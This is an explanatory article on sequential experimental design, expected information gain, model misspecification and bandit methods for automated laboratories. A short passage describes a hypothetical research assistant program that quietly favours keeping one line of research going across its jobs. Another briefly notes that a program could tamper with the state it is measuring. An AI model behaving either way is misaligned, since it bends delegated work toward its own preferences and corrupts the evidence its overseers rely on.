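# Choosing experiments in automated science: sequential design, active learning and whether an autonomous scientist needs goals

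## What does it mean to choose experiments in sequence?

Sequential experimental design is the study of how to choose each experiment using the results so far. Statisticians worked out its main ideas between the 1930s and the 1950s, for factory inspection, crop surveys and medical trials. Computer scientists later developed them under other names, including active learning and Bayesian optimisation. In active learning, a program chooses which data to obtain next. Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model of an expensive experiment's results to search for its best setting. Since the 2000s, researchers have also used such methods to run physical laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, automated equipment carries out an experiment and software uses the result to choose the next one.

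A program that picks experiments needs some measure of how good each one is. Researchers disagree about how far ahead the program must look to be useful as a scientist, and about whether it must also have goals in any stronger sense than having such a measure.

### The experimental loop

A chemist has a reaction that works at 60 °C and fails at 124 °C, and she needs to know, to within one degree, where it begins to fail. She starts with 64 hypotheses, one for each one-degree step between the two temperatures, and gives each a probability of 1/64 because she has no reason to favour any of them. She also needs a model of the experiment, which gives the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis. She then chooses a design, meaning the settings she can control in one experiment (here only the temperature), runs the reaction and notes whether it worked.

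The chemist uses Bayes' rule to update her probabilities after each result. She multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) write θ for the unknown, ξ for the design and y for the result, so the rule is p(θ | y, ξ) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ, ξ). The new probabilities, called the posterior, are the starting point for the next round, and the chemist uses them to choose the next design.

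She could also ignore the loop and lay out a fixed grid. To find the threshold to within a degree, she would test every degree from 61 to 123, which takes 63 runs. If she can do only six, evenly spaced, she will end with an interval about nine degrees wide. Repeated halving narrows the 64 degrees to one in the same six runs. She first runs the reaction at 92 °C. If it fails, the probability of each of the 32 hypotheses above that temperature drops to zero, the probability of each of the 32 below it rises to 1/32, and she does the next run at 76 °C.

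Suppose now that one reading in ten is wrong. A failure at 92 °C then leaves 90% of the probability below that temperature and 10% above it. The temperature that splits the probability evenly is now about 78 °C instead of 76 °C, because some probability remains above 92 °C. Later results can make the upper half more probable again, whereas plain halving cannot recover from a false reading. The chemist may not know the error rate either. Rainforth and colleagues advise updating beliefs about such unknowns too, even when nobody wants to learn them for their own sake, because ignoring them discards information relevant to later choices.

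Halving uses fewer runs than testing the full grid, but it can take longer. If each run takes a day, halving takes six days, while a chemist with 63 vessels could finish the full grid in one. With three vessels she could quarter the interval each day and finish in three days and nine runs. The advantage of going in sequence also depends on which tests are available. Denker (2007), in *Twenty Questions*, points out that an expert at the guessing game can write down all twenty questions before play begins. The chemist could do the same if she could number the 64 intervals in binary and ask about each of the six digits. But a run at one temperature reveals only whether the threshold lies above or below it, so her best second run depends on the result of the first.

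A wrong model is a more serious problem. Suppose the reaction also fails between 80 and 90 °C, which the model doesn't allow for. The run at 92 °C succeeds, the search moves upwards, and the chemist never finds the lower band of failures. Six evenly spaced runs would have included one near 87 °C and revealed it. Rainforth and colleagues say that adaptive designs usually beat designs fixed in advance, but only work as well as the model matches the real process. They add that cruder rules can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

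Grids become impractical as the number of settings grows. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an estimate that, for a procedure with repeated injections of reagent, trying every option takes hours with one injection and up to 10^47 years with 32.

### Three aims that lead to different experiments

So far the chemist has wanted to learn a parameter, the failure temperature, so her best runs cluster around where she expects it to be. She might instead want to know why the reaction fails. Perhaps the catalyst breaks down in the heat, or the solvent boils away. Both theories are consistent with the same threshold at ordinary pressure, so halving the temperature range further cannot distinguish them. A single run just above the threshold at higher pressure can, because pressure raises the solvent's boiling point but should do little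 to protect the catalyst.

Or she might only want the best yield. If yield climbs with temperature until the reaction fails, she will test temperatures where the model predicts a high yield. Once she knows that temperatures near the failure threshold are too risky, she will stop trying to locate it exactly. She may end up with an excellent process without knowing why the reaction fails above that threshold.

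The loop is the same in all three cases, because the unknown θ can be a parameter, the location of an optimum, a future prediction or almost anything else. The cases differ in the quantity that makes one run better than another. For example, King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics, selected experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses. Its successor Eve, built for early drug discovery, put more weight on searching efficiently through chemical compounds.

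An experimenter searching for the best setting may want to estimate where the maximum lies, or to make the sum of all results along the way as large as possible. Robbins (1952) separated these two tasks in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. A development laboratory can accept bad batches if the final recipe is good, but the results along the way matter to a factory that sells every batch and to a doctor whose experimental units are patients.

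### Where the ideas came from

In a note of 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of research projects as an economic problem (Wible, 1994, *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*). For each open question, he compared the value of a small further reduction in error with its cost. In his model, the investigator works on the question with the highest ratio of value to cost until its ratio falls to that of the next question, and then pursues both. Peirce applied the model to a pendulum, asking how long to swing it with the heavy end up and how long with the heavy end down. In later manuscripts, including *On the Justification of Abduction*, he called the art of discovery "purely a question of economics".

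Peirce's calculation divided effort according to expected errors and costs. William Thompson, a pathologist at Yale, instead used the results so far to choose the next step. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) wrote that his work grew out of an interest in research planning, and he defended using even meagre data when action cannot wait. He proposed giving more patients the treatment that looked better so far, without yet abandoning the other. In *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview, the statistician Don Berry says this design is arguably better than the balanced trials that came to dominate medicine. Regulators were slow to take up adaptive trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued its guidance on them only in 2019.

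The next step came from factory inspection. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had inspectors draw a small sample from each lot, accept or reject the lot if the result was clear, and draw a second sample only if it was not. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald extended this to a decision after every item. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) described a test in which the inspector computes the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower bound, and otherwise keeps sampling. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that for two simple hypotheses, such as exactly 1% defective and exactly 3% defective, no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

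The bounds matter because stopping at will can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Robbins considered an experimenter who keeps sampling until the result is significant by such a test. This experimenter is certain to reach significance eventually, even if the effect does not exist and the threshold is so strict that a single test of fixed size would cross it by chance only once in a thousand times.

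Wald's test determines when to stop, but not what to try next. Robbins credited Wald's 1950 book with stating this wider problem in full generality, but noted that it gave no workable methods for practical cases. Robbins's example was a gambler with two coins of unknown bias who earns a dollar for every head. A gambler who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses, over a long run of tosses, at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with someone who knows the better coin. A gambler who picks one coin and never switches can lose 50 cents per toss. Statisticians now call these bandit problems.

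Robbins also described a method, devised with Sutton Monro, that fits the chemist's problem and needs no prior probabilities at all. Let x be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it works, and let the target be the temperature at which half of all runs fail. After run n the next temperature is

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) · (½ − x(n)).

With steps a(n) of 16/n degrees, the chemist goes from 92 °C down to 84 after a failure, up to 88 after a success at 84, and down to about 85.3 after a failure at 88. The steps must shrink fast enough for false readings to average out (the sum of their squares is finite) and slowly enough for the search to cover any distance (their sum is infinite). Under mild conditions, the temperatures then converge on the target. A program can therefore choose experiments in sequence without holding explicit beliefs, although most methods now in use do hold them.

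Two more papers completed the foundations. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) used Claude Shannon's measure of information to score experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. In 1959, Herman Chernoff combined the choice of experiment with Wald's choice of when to stop. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation* (2017) credits him with bringing adaptive design into sequential testing.

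### Planners, objectives and goals

None of these pioneers had to ask whether the experimenter had goals, because the experimenter was a person. The word "goal" is less clear when applied to a program. King, following a standard textbook, describes artificial intelligence as the building of agents that act to maximise their chance of achieving their goals. By that definition, even a halving routine has a goal. Three narrower terms avoid the confusion.

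An objective is the quantity that a program is set to maximise, whoever chose it. A planner is a program that chooses actions by comparing the predicted results of sequences of actions. A goal is a preference about the state of the world that steers a system's behaviour across situations.

The halving routine has an objective, to shrink the interval as much as possible with the next run. It is not a planner, because it compares single runs rather than sequences, and it has no goal, because nothing in it applies to situations outside the search. A chess program is a planner, often looking many moves ahead, but its objective covers only the game. Suppose a research assistant program schedules instruments, orders reagents and drafts summaries, and in each of these jobs tends to favor choices that keep one particular line of research going. That program has a goal in the sense that worries safety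 researchers, even if nobody set that objective and the program never looks more than one step ahead.

If looking five experiments ahead saves money, that is evidence that planning is useful, but it doesn't show whether the system needs preferences about anything beyond the task.

### Five questions to ask of any system

Chen and colleagues classify self-driving laboratories by, among other things, how far ahead they decide, what form their actions take and how people are involved. Five similar questions separate planning from goals, and their answers can vary independently. For example, a system can plan far ahead for a very narrow objective, or only one step ahead with access to an entire laboratory.

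- How many experiments ahead does it look? The halving routine looks one ahead, while a program that runs a cheap test because the result will show which samples deserve an expensive one looks at least two ahead.
- What does its objective cover? It may be the yield of one reaction, the yield together with cost and safety, or something as broad as progress in catalysis.
- Who sets the objective? A chemist may type it in, a language model may draft it from her loosely worded request, or the system may revise it as results arrive.
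- Does anything persist between tasks? A program that deletes its posterior at the end of a search starts the next one from nothing, while one that keeps notes, a budget or a memory of past projects can carry tendencies from one task into another.
- What can it act on? One program can change only the temperature of a single reactor, and another can order chemicals, write and run code, and send messages to people.

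## How does a program measure what an experiment would teach it?

A program can aim to halve an interval as long as all the available runs address the same kind of question. If it must choose between a run at a new temperature and a run at a higher pressure, it needs a common scale to compare them. Bayesian experimental design usually uses the measure Lindley introduced in 1956, now called the expected information gain.

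### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a design ξ is

EIG(ξ) = average of [ log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) ].

As before, θ is the unknown and y is the result. The first probability, p(y | θ, ξ), comes from the model of the experiment and is how likely the result y would be if the unknown had the value θ. The second, p(y | ξ), is how likely the same result is to somebody who does not know θ. It is the average of the first over all values of θ, weighted by their current probabilities. The difference between the two logarithms is large when knowing θ would have made the result much easier to predict.

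The program takes the average over simulated experiments. For each one, it draws a value of θ from its current probabilities, simulates a result from that value, and computes the difference. If the logarithms are base 2, the average is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, is the average of −log p(θ). It is zero when one possibility is certain and three bits when eight are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ) equals p(θ | y, ξ) / p(θ), so the bracket in the formula also equals log p(θ | y, ξ) − log p(θ). Averaging this difference gives the expected information gain, which is therefore the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it.

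Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive the use of a logarithm in expected information gain from a forecasting game. The experimenter publishes a probability forecast for θ before the experiment and another after it. A judge scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Under this rule, she maximizes her expected score only by reporting her real beliefs, and the expected rise in her score from the first forecast to the second equals the expected information gain.

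### One faulty part in eight

A machine has eight parts, one of which is faulty. Each part is equally likely to be the faulty one, so the entropy is three bits. A technician can connect a tester to any group of parts to find out whether the faulty part is in the group.

| Test | Gain from each result | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four parts, no errors | 1 bit either way | 1 bit |
| One part, no errors | 3 bits (one time in eight) or 0.19 bits | 0.54 bits |
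| Four parts, wrong 10% of the time | 0.85 bits when right, −2.32 bits when wrong | 0.53 bits |

The perfect test of four parts always leaves four candidates, which reduces the entropy from three bits to two, so it yields one bit. The perfect test of one part has a one-in-eight chance of leaving a single candidate, and so no entropy. Otherwise it leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the test yields 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

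An unreliable test of four parts never rules anything out. After a positive signal, each of the four tested parts has a 22.5% probability of being faulty, and each of the others has 2.5%. A false signal cuts the probability of the faulty part from 12.5% to 2.5%, so the table shows a negative gain for that outcome. An error in one reading out of ten removes almost half the value of the test. Three perfect tests of four parts can identify the fault, but it takes at least six unreliable ones to supply the same three bits, and some doubt will remain even then.

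### Why the quantity is hard to compute

With eight parts and two possible signals, the program adds up sixteen terms, but most experiments have far more possible results. Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015) studied a polluted industrial site in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*. The unknown was how easily fluids pass through the different soils, and a design was a set of five places to measure the pollutant's concentration. To score each set, their program had to simulate how the pollutant would spread for many possible values of the soils' permeability.

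The difficult term is p(y | ξ), because it is an average over every possible soil and the program must compute it again for each simulated set of readings. The obvious method, nested Monte Carlo, estimates p(y | ξ) by drawing M further values of θ for each of N simulated results, which requires N × M evaluations of the model.

According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to a/N + b/M², where a and b are constants. For a fixed amount of computation, it is best to make M proportional to the square root of N. The typical error then falls only with the cube root of the total computation, so an estimate ten times as accurate takes a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average. The estimate is also too high on average, because the formula subtracts the logarithm of a noisy average, which tends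 to lie below the logarithm of the true average.

These errors do further harm when a program searches for the design with the highest estimate, because it tends to find designs whose estimates happen to be too high. Abdulsamad and colleagues measured the loss in a simulated regression with ten settings to choose. A routine that only tried to increase the noisy estimate ended about 10% short of the best attainable information. A second routine, which adjusts a probability distribution over designs and is penalized for moving away from an even spread, fell about 2.5% short.

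Much of the recent progress comes from replacing the exact information gain with a bound that is easier to compute. Tsilifis and colleagues assumed that measurement errors follow the same normal distribution everywhere. This makes the first term of the formula constant, so the best design is the one whose predicted readings are most spread out. They then replaced the average logarithm of p(y | ξ) with the logarithm of its average, which gives a lower bound on the information gain. The program can compute this bound from a plain average over pairs of simulated soils and readings, which removes the inner-loop bias. They used the bound to choose sampling points on the real site and updated the soil estimates with field measurements taken there.

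Variational methods train an approximation to p(y | ξ) once and reuse it for every simulated result. Training then adds to the computation needed for averaging instead of multiplying it, and in principle the typical error is again inversely proportional to the square root of the total computation. A poor approximation gives the simulated results too little probability on average, so this method yields an upper bound on the expected information gain. Approximating the posterior p(θ | y, ξ) instead yields a lower bound, which is more useful for choosing designs. A program can adjust the design and the approximation together to raise a lower bound, because improving either one raises it, whereas it could raise an upper bound by making the approximation worse.

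To compute a contrastive bound, the program draws a "true" value of θ from its beliefs, simulates a result from it, and draws M decoy values from the same beliefs. It then divides the probability of the result under the true value by the average probability across all M + 1 values. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over many repetitions, is a lower bound on the information gain. The bound cannot exceed log₂(M + 1), so it can reach at most three bits with seven decoys, and reaching ten bits takes at least 1,023. Rainforth and colleagues note that a contrastive lower bound and a nested Monte Carlo upper bound together bracket the true information gain. These gradient-based methods still work poorly when the choices are discrete, such as which catalyst to use.

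### Uncertainty, disagreement and usefulness

Uncertainty sampling, a rule that takes much less computation, picks the experiment whose result the program can least predict. It works when measurements contain little noise. But suppose the technician also has a broken tester that lights up at random. Its signal is as hard to predict as the result of a perfect test of four parts, so uncertainty sampling ranks the two equally. It even ranks the broken tester above a perfect test of one part.

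Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this mistake with a rearrangement of the same formula:

EIG(ξ) = entropy of y − average entropy of y once θ is known.

The second term is noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the experimenter knew the answer. For the broken tester, both terms are one bit, so the score is zero. For the test that errs 10% of the time, they are 1 and 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53 bits. A design scores highly when each hypothesis strongly favors one result but the hypotheses differ on which, so Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. BALD also needs less computation. Scoring 1,000 candidates with two possible results each would take 2,000 trial updates of the posterior in the original form, whereas BALD can score them all from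 the current posterior.

"Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" compares BALD with eight other methods on artificial and standard classification data. Uncertainty sampling did poorly on an artificial set with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. It did as well as BALD on many of the standard sets, which the paper takes as a sign that those data contained little noise. BALD occasionally chose badly at the very start, when the model had too little data, so the paper suggests picking the first few points at random.

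BALD measures information about a model's parameters. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses it to choose galaxies for labelling, defines an informative galaxy as one that is "informative for the model", whether or not it would interest an astronomer. Such information can be useless for the predictions a program has to make. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) consider a program that must predict a flexible curve between 0 and 1 but may measure it anywhere. If it spreads more and more measurements over points ever further away, it gains unlimited information about the curve as a whole but, in the limit, none about the part it must predict. In their experiments, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual cases that are informative about the parameters but irrelevant to the predictions.

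Expected predictive information gain, an alternative to BALD, measures how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about predictions for cases drawn from a stated target population. It gave better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models, most clearly when the pool contained many irrelevant cases. Somebody has to specify which cases matter, and if nobody can, the program has to treat the pool as the target.

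A stricter measure counts only information that would change a decision. Suppose parts 1 to 4 of the machine are on one board, parts 5 to 8 are on another, and the technician will swap a whole board. A perfect test of parts 1 to 4 yields one bit about which part is faulty and tells her which board to swap. A perfect test of parts 1, 2, 5 and 6 also yields one bit, but leaves both boards equally likely to be faulty. If a wrong swap costs $100, the first test saves her $50 on average and the second saves nothing.

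Making the target the faulty board rather than the faulty part would correct the scores in this case. But information about the right target can also be useless. If she is already 90% sure that the first board is faulty, a test that errs one time in five still yields 0.1 bits about which board it is. Even if the test points to the second board, the first is still 69% likely to be the faulty one, so no result of this one test can change what she does.

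Many programs score only information. Houlsby and colleagues note that experimenters may not know in advance how serious different errors would be, or may want one model to serve several purposes, and that expected losses often take a lot of computation. In their comparison, the best method that minimised expected losses needed about as many data points as BALD (a median of 1.4 more), even though it knew all the test cases beforehand and used far more computing time. Tsilifis and colleagues acknowledge that earlier groundwater studies valued samples in money, and that the best sampling points can depend on the decision as well as on what is unknown. They left costs out to isolate the role of uncertainty. They also assumed that the best way to improve predictions is to learn the model's parameters, which they called a restrictive assumption and which can fail badly, as the flexible curve shows.

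### When the true process lies outside the model

Suppose that all eight parts are sound and the fault is in the wiring. The technician tests parts 1 to 4, then parts 5 and 6, then part 7, and gets a negative signal each time. These three error-free tests have supplied all three bits, so the program now assigns a probability of 1 that part 8 is faulty, although nobody has tested it. The program will not propose testing part 8, because every further test has an expected gain of zero.

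If the program had started with a 1% probability that no part was faulty, that probability would have risen to about 7% after the three tests. A test of part 8 would then score 0.38 bits, more than any other. This remedy works only for possibilities that somebody has thought of and can describe well enough to predict results from them.

A wrong model can mislead any statistical analysis, but here it also determines which data are collected. Rainforth and colleagues give straight-line regression as an extreme case. Measurements at the two ends of the range are the most informative about a line's slope, so the program takes all of them there. Suppose a chemist models yield as a straight line in temperature, while the true yield is 40% at both ends of her range and 80% in the middle. Her program will fit a flat line at 40% and become more certain of it with every run. One run in the middle would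 reveal the mistake, but after equal numbers of runs at the two ends, the program gives the middle the lowest score.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, used simulations to measure how choosing measurements by expected information gain can worsen predictions when the model is wrong. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, they compared 100 measurements chosen this way with 100 chosen at random. The true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the model allowed for a quadratic or cubic curve, the measurements chosen for information gain gave good predictions sooner, and both methods ended equally accurate. When the model allowed only a straight line, they led to worse predictions than the random measurements.

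The harm grew with the distance between the model and the truth. Sloman and colleagues had expected this because a worse model would lead to worse measurements. In these regressions, however, the best places to measure do not depend on the results, so the sample was equally lopsided however wrong the model was, and the same lopsidedness did more damage when the model was further off.

A second simulation tested choices between gambles. The program assumed that people follow expected utility, the classical theory of rational choice, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. After 100 questions, the program that picked the most informative gambles predicted choices less well than one that picked them at random. Psychologists use adaptive questions like these to estimate traits such as willingness to take risks, and Sloman and colleagues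 warn that biased estimates could lead to poor treatment recommendations. No real people took part, so the size of the effect in actual studies is unknown.

In the regressions, Sloman and colleagues also found that the gap between chosen and random sampling disappeared when they raised the standard deviation of the noise in the model tenfold. They then repeated the test with the original, lopsided measurements and got almost the same improvement. So the extra noise helped by making predictions vaguer, which meant wrong ones were penalized less, and hardly at all by improving the choice of measurements. The drawback is that a chemist who assumes ten times the noise needs about a hundred times as many runs to claim the same precision.

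### Designing for a wrong model

Sloman and colleagues recommend testing the model for errors and setting aside some trials for exploration. Random runs spread over the whole range would have revealed the chemist's curve, but would have left fewer runs for the points selected using the model.

Another approach is to change the score. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the squared error of a fitted model into three terms, averaged over the cases that matter:

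(best − truth)² + (fitted − best)² + 2 (best − truth)(fitted − best).

Here "best" is the prediction of the best version the model allows, and "fitted" is the prediction of the version the program learned from its data. The third term can lower or raise the squared error. If the best line predicts a yield 10 points too high and the fitted line predicts 4 points lower than the best line, the squared error is 100 + 16 − 80 = 36. If the fitted line predicts 4 points higher instead, the squared error is 100 + 16 + 80 = 196.

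Tang and colleagues therefore add two considerations to informativeness: whether the measurements resemble the cases of interest, and whether they are likely to shift the fit in the direction that offsets the model's error. In their experiments, the combined score did better than informativeness alone. But a program cannot observe the direction of its model's error, so it has to estimate it. Abdulsamad and colleagues object that the method also depends on having a sample of the cases of interest.

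In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) change how the program learns by replacing the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function. They then compute the expected gain from the altered update. Their method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right, and tended to do better when it was wrong.

The 2026 maximin method of Abdulsamad and colleagues treats design as a game against an imagined opponent. The experimenter commits to a way of choosing designs, and the opponent then replaces the assumed process with the one that makes the experiment least informative. The experimenter aims to learn as much as possible in that worst case. An opponent without limits could make the results independent of θ, so that no experiment would teach anything. The method therefore allows only processes whose probabilities diverge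 from the model's by no more than a fixed amount. A larger limit reflects less trust in the model.

The solution contains a number α between 0 and 1 that stands for this trust, and it changes the updating rule to

p(θ | y, ξ) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ, ξ)^α.

At α = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and lower values give each result less weight. With α = ½, a positive signal from the technician's unreliable tester would raise the probability of the four tested parts to 75% instead of 90%. Changing α also changes how designs are scored. For α close to 1, the score is roughly the ordinary expected gain minus a penalty for gains that vary between outcomes. A perfect test of four parts has no penalty because it always yields one bit, while a test of one part is penalized because it usually yields little and occasionally yields three bits.

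Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in two settings, running 10,000 simulated experiments in each. In the first, a straight-line regression, measurements contained more extreme values than the model allowed for. The robust method reduced the typical error by about 4% compared with the best ordinary design. In the second, a comparison of two variants of a product, success rates varied more than the model assumed. The best ordinary design was barely better than a random one, and the best robust setting cut the error by about a third.

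In both settings, though, the model had the average response right and only the scatter wrong, so neither includes the mistake that Sloman and colleagues studied, in which a program treats a curve as a straight line. A worst-case rule can also lead to odd designs. In a test with 100 subjects, five of the eight settings of α assigned nobody to one of the two variants, which leaves the experiment with no data on that variant. The errors were still slightly lower than with designs from Barlas and colleagues' method. Abdulsamad and colleagues accept that their method may be too cautious. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and how to adjust it as results arrive is an open problem.

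### A target that somebody chose

Every version of the formula contains an unknown that somebody chose, such as the temperature at which the chemist's reaction fails or the reason it fails. Sloman and colleagues write that the utility function "encodes the goals of the experiment". Those goals belong to the experimenter, who derived the program's objective from them.

The goal of reducing uncertainty about θ is much narrower than curiosity. A run that would reveal an unexpected compound scores zero if the model gives that compound no bearing on θ. The goal also differs from a preference for the truth, because the program computes its score entirely from results simulated within its model. In the case of the faulty wiring, the program had reached the lowest possible uncertainty while its answer was wrong.

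The technician's program, like the halving routine, applies its preference about its own probabilities only within its one search. This is true even if someone objects that the preference is about the world because the probabilities are stored in a computer. The case is less clear when information gain is used to train a system that acts in many settings. Rainforth and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have used information gain as a reward to encourage exploration. A system trained this way might carry a general tendency to seek information into new tasks, and that tendency could count as a goal.

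The formula also normally assumes that a design reveals θ without changing it. If a program could replace parts, it could become certain about the machine's state by changing that state, a problem related to tampering with sources of information. The technician's program can't do this because its list of designs contains only tests.

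## How do bandit methods search for better materials and drugs?

The technician's tests were useful only for what they revealed about the fault. When a chemist looks for a better catalyst, any test may also turn up the catalyst she wants. She can exploit what she knows by testing something similar to her best catalyst so far, which will probably do well. She can also explore by testing something unfamiliar, which will probably do worse but might do much better. Bandit methods are rules for balancing exploitation and exploration.

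### Regret and best-arm identification

A factory has two catalysts. One gives an average yield of 80% and the other 70%, but the manager doesn't know which is which. His regret is the yield he loses by not using the better catalyst from the start. After n batches it is

regret = n · μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ),

where μ* is the average yield of the better catalyst and μᵢ is the average yield of the one he used for batch i. If he makes six of his first ten batches with the worse catalyst, his regret is 60 percentage points. Robbins's figure of 17.2 cents per toss was a limit on regret of this kind, averaged over a long game.

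Suppose the manager keeps picking a catalyst at random for every tenth batch. Half of those batches use the worse catalyst, so he loses half a point per batch on average, however much evidence he has. Better rules explore less as evidence builds up, and their average regret per batch falls towards zero.

In a development laboratory, where only the final recipe matters, the task is called best-arm identification. An "arm" is one option, named after the lever on a slot machine. The natural measure of performance is the chance of a wrong recommendation, or the yield lost because of it. To tell two similar catalysts apart in the fewest runs, the laboratory should test them about equally often, whereas the factory should use the apparent loser less and less.

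### Predicting untested options

The chemist can test two catalysts many times each, but with hundreds of options she needs to use results from some to predict how the others will perform. Bayesian optimisation usually does this with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the result of every untested option, with a margin of uncertainty, on the assumption that similar options give similar results.

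Suppose she expects a yield of 50 at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 20. She also assumes that the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/800), which is close to 1 for neighbouring temperatures and close to 0 for distant ones. She then measures a yield of 80 at 90 °C, with negligible error. If ρ is the correlation between 90 °C and some other temperature, the model's prediction there becomes

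mean = 50 + ρ · (80 − 50), standard deviation = 20 · √(1 − ρ²).

At 100 °C the correlation is 0.88, so the prediction rises to about 76 ± 9. At 130 °C the correlation is only 0.14, so the prediction rises only slightly, to 54 ± 20. With more measurements, the program does the same calculation with matrices. The number 800 determines how far from a measured temperature the result still affects predictions, and a poor value makes the program too confident or too slow to learn.

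Unlike temperatures, catalysts have no obvious distance between them, so the chemist has to describe each one by a list of properties, such as size and electric charge, and hope that catalysts with similar lists behave alike.

### Choosing between two catalysts

The program now needs an acquisition function, which scores each candidate by how worthwhile it would be to test. Suppose the best yield so far is 70. Catalyst A resembles the one that achieved it, and the model predicts a yield of 70 ± 2. Catalyst B is less like anything the chemist has tried, and the model predicts 65 ± 10. The margins are standard deviations of normal distributions.

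| Rule | Catalyst A | Catalyst B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction (greedy) | 70 | 65 | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.80 | 1.98 | B |
| Upper bound, two standard deviations | 74 | 85 | B |
| Thompson sampling | 69% of the time | 31% of the time | A or B |

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a test would raise the best yield, counting a disappointing result as zero because the chemist can always go back to her 70. A has a 50% chance of beating 70, but by only 1.6 points on average when it does. B has a 31% chance, and beats it by 6.4 points on average. For a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a best result so far of f, the formula is

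EI = (μ − f) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − f)/σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. For B, z is −0.5 and the formula gives −5 × 0.309 + 10 × 0.352 = 1.98.

An upper confidence bound ranks each catalyst by how good it could plausibly be, here its predicted value plus two standard deviations. The experimenter chooses the number of standard deviations, and raising it above 0.625 moves the top rank from A to B.

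Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for medical trials, draws one possible yield from each catalyst's predicted distribution and tests the catalyst with the higher draw. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the difference between the draws (B minus A) has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of √(2² + 10²) = 10.2, so the method tests B about 31% of the time. The randomness helps when a laboratory runs many tests at once, because repeated draws spread a batch over several candidates.

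Expected improvement favours B, the riskier test, even if this is the chemist's last experiment. The program can choose B without looking ahead to later experiments because the chemist keeps the better of the old result and the new one. If she had to sell the new batch, A would be the better last choice by five points.

### When one score per option is enough

Expected improvement considers only the next test. To get the best result from a whole series, a program would normally have to compare sequences of tests, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story in which an eminent researcher, asked what he would say if told that the bandit problem had been solved, replied that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved. In the 1970s, the British statistician John Gittins showed that a large class of bandit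 problems can be solved with a single score for each option.

Scully and Terenin explain the idea with boxes. A player has already opened a box containing $10. Two more boxes cost $1 each to open. Box 1 contains $14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains $18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. She may open as many as she likes but keeps the contents of only one, much as the chemist ends up with one catalyst.

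After the opening cost, box 1 offers an expected improvement of ½ × 4 − 1 = $1, and box 2 offers ⅕ × 8 − 1 = $0.60. A program that looks only one step ahead therefore opens box 1 first, and opens box 2 only if box 1 is empty. This plan is worth $11.30 on average, but starting with box 2 is worth $11.40. A player who starts with box 2 has to pay for a second box more often, which costs her an extra 30 cents on average. But one time in ten both boxes contain money, and she then takes $18 instead of $14, which adds 40 cents on average. Scully and Terenin note that in other examples the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

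The Gittins index of a box is the amount of money in hand at which the player would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. This is the value G at which the average of max(contents − G, 0) equals the cost of opening it. For box 1 it is $12, because ½ × (14 − 12) = 1, and for box 2 it is $13. The best plan is to keep opening the box with the highest index until the money in hand exceeds every remaining index. If a test costs the chemist the equivalent of one point of yield, catalyst A has an index of 69.6 and catalyst B has an index of 74.0. She should test B, but A is not worth testing at all because its index is below the yield of 70 she already has.

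A factory's choice is harder because each use of a catalyst earns money as well as information. Suppose a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today, a dollar the day after is worth 81 cents, and so on. In *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023), the index for this kind of problem is the highest value, over all rules for when to stop using the option, of

(expected discounted earnings until stopping) / (expected discounted time until stopping).

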